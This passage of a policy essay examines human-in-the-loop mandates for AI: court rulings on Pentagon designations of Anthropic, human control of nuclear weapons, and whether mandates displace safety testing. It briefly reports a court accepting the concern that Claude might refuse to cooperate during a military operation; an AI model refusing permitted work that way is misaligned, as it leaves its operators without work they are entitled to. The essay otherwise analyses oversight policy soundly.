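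Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was invalid and unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the law behind this second designation as requiring no bad intent from the supplier. The judges accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

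The judges were ruling on procurement law and free speech, not on whether a weapon needs a human decision-maker. The Pentagon could also argue, without wanting autonomous weapons, that elected governments rather than their suppliers should decide how an army fights. But the dispute shows that a voluntary condition does little to restrain a customer that can exclude the company and buy elsewhere. A law would be harder to ignore, though the same government helps write it and can exempt its own armed forces. The AI Act, for instance, does not cover military uses.

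### Why nuclear launch was easier

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

Keeping a human in control of nuclear weapons has few drawbacks for a government. It may go decades without launching one, so there are few decisions for human approval to slow down. Leaders also want to keep this power for themselves, and a machine that could start a nuclear war without them would threaten them as much as it threatened their enemies. If it launched by mistake, their own country would suffer the retaliation. Each nuclear power therefore has its own reasons to keep a person in charge, even though it can't inspect its rivals' command systems.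 Drone commanders have the opposite incentives, because they make many decisions, have seconds for each one and may lose a battle by waiting.

The agreement was also easy to reach because it required so little. It was a statement rather than a treaty, provided for no inspections, and committed both sides to something they said they already did. It covered only the decision to use the weapons. AI could still analyse satellite and radar data and warn a president of incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond might have no way to check the warning.

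In 2025 the General Assembly passed a broader version, which demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Three of those four had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, so those three were probably objecting to the wider scope, or to the Assembly telling them what to do, and not to the principle.

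Pressure to escape a rule that a person must approve each large training run would fall somewhere between the pressure for drones and that for nuclear weapons. Few decisions would be needed, and waiting a day to start a 100-day run adds only 1 per cent to the time it takes. The United States could accept that delay without giving Chinese developers much of an advantage. But a government that wants to win a race gains from each more capable model, whereas it doesn't gain from a nuclear launch. If approvers blocked one run in three, the delay would become a serious disadvantage, and rivalry would put officials under pressure to replace the approvers or drop the rule.

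Governments would have a stronger reason to keep such a rule if they believed that a dangerous training run, like an accidental nuclear launch, threatened the country that carried it out. Each would then want its own approvers to refuse such a run, whatever the other side did. A government that thinks the main danger is falling behind would see that refusal as helping its rival.

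## Whether a mandate weakens the demand for technical safety

Even a mandate that no company escapes could leave people less safe if it led them to demand less of the AI system itself. Critics fear that once a law guarantees a human reviewer, voters will lose interest in technical safety and developers will put less work into it. Supporters expect a first victory to bring advocates the allies and experience they need to win stricter laws. Researchers do not appear to have measured either effect for AI, so most of the evidence is drawn by analogy from climate policy.

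Critics fear that a mandate could weaken the demand for technical safety among three groups. Voters could stop asking for stricter laws, legislators could consider the problem solved, and companies could test less because a reviewer will check the results. Each group could react independently. A company might cut its testing while voters are still angry, and a legislature might move on even though companies test as much as ever. A clause that forbids companies to cut their testing therefore would not keep voters interested.

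### Voters who think the problem is solved

The best evidence that a mild measure can reduce support for a strong one comes from six experiments that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published in 2019. The researchers asked people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a nudge, a measure that steers choices without forbidding or taxing anything. The nudge would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out.

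In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax, and 70 per cent accepted it. The other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 per cent chose the tax, with or without the nudge. Since they could have chosen both, presumably some of those who didn't choose the tax thought the nudge was enough.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with 800 people, support fell by only about 8 points, which could have been due to chance. But in another experiment it fell from 45 to 26 per cent. A nudge about retirement savings in that same experiment left support for the carbon tax at 44 per cent, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect appeared even among graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had worked on policy. Of these graduates, 76 per cent supported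 the tax when they considered it first and 59 per cent when they considered the nudge first.

The researchers also found a remedy. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70 per cent when people considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. It rose to 72 per cent when the researchers explained beforehand how little the nudge would do about carbon emissions. Advocates could similarly tell voters that a human reviewer will miss many dangerous actions, so developers must also test their systems. This is an awkward message for a campaign, but the explanation in the experiment did not measurably reduce support for the nudge.

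A human-in-the-loop mandate resembles the nudge because it is easy to like and would burden the industry less than a licensing regime. The public may also overrate it, as the participants overrated the nudge, which they generally considered at least as effective as the tax. But the participants would have paid the tax themselves through higher prices, so they had a reason to prefer something cheaper. Telling them that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes restored their support for the tax. Few voters expect to pay for a developer's safety tests, so they may be less tempted to accept a mandate as a substitute.

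Later research has had mixed results. In a follow-up, *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, a team that included two of the same researchers, propose that personal and systemic solutions compete for people's limited attention. In their experiments, people who had read about changes in individual behaviour later suggested more such changes and held governments less responsible. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, looked for this effect in Iran and Australia and did not find it. They showed 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students ten climate policies each, either mostly individual measures or mostly government ones. In a second experiment, more than 600 Australian adults saw only one kind of measure or took a science quiz. Support for government policies stayed high whatever people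 had read.

Ghasemi and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between a nudge and a tax, so their results don't overturn the 2019 experiments. They do suggest that hearing about a weaker measure is not enough to reduce support for a stronger one. Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires*, however, describes a study in which Americans became less willing to act collectively after interventions that dealt only with individual behaviour.

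Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after people had read something. A longer study followed almost 2,800 Australians who answered an annual climate survey at least twice between 2021 and 2024. Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) explains that people with greener habits also supported climate policies more. But when someone's habits became greener in one year, their support for policies was no higher or lower the next year than it would otherwise have been. People's values probably explain both their habits and their support for policies. But taking up cycling is very different from winning a law, and a campaign's supporters might still stop campaigning after a victory.

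Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings that AI could destroy humanity distract people from its present harms, such as bias. In three experiments, they showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. It seems, then, that people can become more concerned about one AI risk without becoming less concerned about another. But safety advocates also need to know whether solving a present problem, or appearing to solve it, reduces demand for protection against catastrophe. The experiments didn't test this, because the headlines only described dangers and never reported that a legislature had dealt with them.

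### First laws that create supporters for later ones

Other climate researchers have found that an early, popular measure can make a strict one easier to pass. Jonas Meckling and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended that governments begin with subsidies and tax rebates for clean energy and put a price on carbon later. According to *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), two-thirds of the countries, states and other jurisdictions that had adopted carbon pricing had introduced incentives for clean energy first, including California, Denmark and Germany.

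The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it leaves out places that subsidised clean energy but never priced carbon. Places with many environmentalists might also have adopted both policies whichever came first. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023) report an experiment on voters in Switzerland, run just before a national vote on climate law, in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*. They conclude that starting with policies that benefit people can increase support for costlier ones.

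Meckling and colleagues' explanation is more useful to advocates than the figure. Subsidies help solar and wind companies grow, and those companies then lobby for a carbon price, which also benefits them by making their competitors' coal and gas more expensive.

A human-in-the-loop mandate lacks that connection. It creates jobs for reviewers, whose unions would defend it and might ask for longer reviews. The unions would have little reason to lobby for tests of dangerous capabilities, and tests that made the software more reliable could weaken the case for keeping reviewers. A law requiring companies to hire outside auditors would fit the climate pattern better, since auditing firms would profit from a second law requiring more audits. A mandate would also fit better if it required regulators to plant errors and measure how many of them the reviewers caught, because it would create a profession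 of people who know how to test AI systems.

Early laws can also build up a regulator. *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, from the Potsdam climate research institute PIK, gives the example of the California Air Resources Board. The state set up the board in the 1960s, and over the following decade it gained expertise and public trust in managing air quality. Dallas Burtraw, one of the researchers, thinks that expertise and trust were instrumental in the state's later carbon permit trading scheme.

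What follows a mandate therefore depends partly on who enforces it. California's "No Robo Bosses" Act assigns enforcement to the Labor Commissioner, whose staff will learn much about how employers fire people but nothing about how developers train models. If a legislature gave a mandate to an agency with engineers and the power to inspect AI systems, that agency could take on safety testing later. Advocates who defend a mandate as a first step should be able to say whom it would lead to want the second step, and who could enforce that step.

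### Legislators who count the problem as solved

Legislators might move on even if voters don't, because they have many other issues to handle and can tell constituents that they have acted. The closest evidence is again about the environment. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

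The activists' reaction should worry advocates who think only the general public is easily satisfied. A mandate would also put a reviewer in every company it covered, which matches the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. The programs they studied were voluntary, though, and companies use such programs partly to head off legislation. An AI company could do the same by hiring reviewers before any law required them. A mandate is legislation, and passing one might make officials more confident about regulating AI.

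Some American bills waive disclosure of AI use after human review, so legislators have already accepted review in place of another safeguard. Khan warns that even a cursory review can become an "escape clause". Suppose a clinic sends patients 500 AI-written letters a day. A nurse could spend five seconds on each, about 42 minutes in total, and the clinic could then leave the AI disclosure off all 500. The patients would lose a warning that might have made them check the letter, and would get almost no protection in return.

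European law contains a similar exchange. Wilson and colleagues point out that the word "solely" in the GDPR limits people's access to information about an automated decision as well as their right to challenge it. Someone refused a loan may therefore learn less about how the software works if a clerk signed the refusal than if the software issued it alone. Colorado's rules and California's privacy regulations make the exchange harder to abuse, because a company escapes its other duties only if the reviewer analyses the case properly.

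These exemptions are the most direct evidence in AI law that human review can displace other protections. They don't show that it displaces technical safety, because telling a patient about the software is different from testing it. But a legislature that waives disclosure because of human review could later waive testing for the same reason. Advocates could prevent this with a sentence in the bill stating that human review does not reduce any duty to test, disclose or report.

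The rest of the 2026 record gives critics less support. Spatola, who fears that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American government, also describes how Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana combine it with measures such as inventories of the AI systems that agencies use and assessments of their effects. Khan finds that human-in-the-loop bills have become more detailed and sophisticated over time, which suggests that the early ones did not satisfy everybody. In September 2026, the month Governor Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses" Act, California also enacted legislation on AI auditors.

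The California example is weak evidence. The two bills went through the legislature at about the same time, so legislators voted on the auditor bill before they could see any effect of the firing law. California also passes more AI laws than most states, and would probably have passed several in 2026 whatever happened to any one bill. Nobody knows whether the auditor bill would have been stronger if the firing bill had failed.

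The demands of the coalition for human control are similarly weak evidence. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* asks for review before development and a ban on superintelligence alongside human control, so its signatories evidently don't think that any one of these replaces the others. Voters expressed similar views in the accompanying poll, where 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. But signing a list of 33 principles or agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and neither group had yet won anything that might have satisfied it. People who organise a campaign are also the least likely to lose interest in it.

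A small loss of political interest would not necessarily make a mandate harmful, because the mandate may do some good. Suppose a mandate would prevent 2 per cent of the expected harm from AI and a strict testing law would prevent 40 per cent. Passing the mandate would do more harm than good if it lowered the testing law's chances by more than 5 percentage points (2 ÷ 40). The mandate could not lower them that far if the testing law had only a 3 per cent chance of passing, but if it had a 30 per cent chance, a modest loss of interest would be enough. The displacement argument is therefore strongest when advocates are close to winning a better policy.

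### Companies that review instead of testing

A company could respond to a mandate by testing its system less, since a person will check the results anyway. Suppose reviewers catch a share c of the system's errors, and reduced testing multiplies the number of errors by k. The remaining risk is k × (1 − c) times the original, so the mandate increases risk when k is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − c).

| Share of errors that reviewers catch (c) | Remaining risk if errors double (k = 2) | Increase in errors that cancels the benefit |
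|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 1.73 times the original | 1.16 times |
| 30% | 1.40 times | 1.43 times |
| 50% | Unchanged | 2 times |
| 75% | 0.50 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 0.20 times | 10 times |

Anthropic's testers have the lowest catch rate in the table. With reviewers like them, a 16 per cent rise in errors would cancel the benefit of review. With reviewers who catch three-quarters of errors, the company would have to let errors quadruple before the public was worse off.

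The rule is simpler if the company stops testing altogether. Replacing tests with reviewers then does harm whenever the tests caught a larger share of errors than the reviewers do. For example, if the tests removed 60 per cent of errors, dropping them multiplies errors by 2.5, and reviewers would have to catch at least 60 per cent to make up for it. The same comparison applies to an automated check that runs while the system is in use, such as Anthropic's classifier, which stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

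In the model, reviewers are equally good at catching every error, which is unlikely. Suppose a company has 100 errors with testing and 200 without it, and reviewers catch 30 per cent of the original 100. If the 100 new errors are obvious and reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, 80 errors get through (70 + 10), and the mandate still helps. If the new errors are subtle and reviewers catch only 10 per cent of them, 160 get through, and the mandate does harm. Tests for deception or hidden capabilities look for problems that a reviewer can't see in the output, so safety advocates should worry more about losing those tests than about losing tests for spelling mistakes or crashes.

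Whether a company would cut its testing depends partly on what errors cost it. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and cuts a company's errors from 20 a year to 10, and each error costs the company $20,000. The test prevents $200,000 of losses, so the company runs it. If a mandate then adds reviewers who catch 75 per cent of errors, dropping the test would let only 2.5 more errors through each year. Those would cost $50,000, so the company would save money by dropping the test. Even then, 5 errors a year would get through, half as many as before the mandate.

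The outcome is much worse if the company overestimates its reviewers. If it believes they catch 75 per cent of errors when they catch 30, it still drops the test, but 14 errors get through instead of 10. If it had known the true figure, it would have kept the test, because the extra errors would have cost it $140,000. Measuring reviewers' catch rates would therefore help prevent this substitution and show whether they can do the job. Shifting liability to the reviewers would further weaken the company's reason to test.

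A mandate could also lead a company to test more. A reviewer who keeps rejecting bad output delays the company's work, and fixing the system may be cheaper than paying for the delay. Reviewers' notes also show engineers where the system fails. But reviewers have these effects only if they reject things, so a token reviewer would not lead a company to test more.

Companies have shifted work from technical safeguards to people, and the other way, without being legally required to. Uber disabled its test cars' factory-fitted emergency brakes and relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency. Anthropic built its classifier partly in response to approval fatigue. A law requiring a person to approve every command would have given Anthropic less reason to build it, because users would still have had to approve each command. A law that allowed an automated check instead, if it performed better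 than people, would have preserved the incentive.

### How to measure the effect

Researchers could test the effect on voters with a survey experiment like those on the carbon tax. They would tell some respondents that a human-in-the-loop law is already in force and others that it was proposed but failed, then ask everyone whether they support independent safety tests. A third group would read that the law had passed and how many errors reviewers usually miss, to test whether the remedy from the carbon tax experiments works for AI. A fourth would read about a new AI law on something unrelated, such as copyright, to check whether people are just tired of AI laws.

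Suppose 72 per cent of those who read that the proposal had failed would support independent safety tests. Researchers would need about 1,330 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 5,300 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 67 per cent among those who read that the proposal was in force. They should also ask respondents to do something that takes effort, such as writing to a legislator, because people can still agree with a policy long after they stop working for it. Surveying respondents again six months later would show whether any effect lasts.

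Legislators are harder to study because there are fewer of them. Researchers could run the same experiment on state officials, as Malhotra and colleagues did. They could also compare the fate of testing bills in states where a mandate narrowly passed and states where it narrowly failed, but with only fifty states, this comparison would probably detect only a large effect.

To find out how companies respond to a mandate, researchers would need to count errors before human review. A legislature could help by starting the mandate in different years for different companies, in random order. Suppose errors rose from 10 to 14 per 1,000 decisions at companies that had to comply, and from 10 to 11 at companies still waiting. The mandate would then have multiplied errors by about 1.27 (1.4 ÷ 1.1). The remaining risk would fall to 0.89 times its level without the mandate if reviewers caught 30 per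 cent of the errors, but rise to 1.10 times that level if they caught 13.6 per cent.

This method would work for the hundreds of lenders or insurers, but not for the handful of companies that develop the most capable AI models. A regulator could instead require each of these developers to report which safety tests it ran and how many staff worked on them, starting at least a year before a mandate took effect. If a developer then dropped a test, the regulator could ask why and find out, without a statistical study, whether a human reviewer had replaced it.
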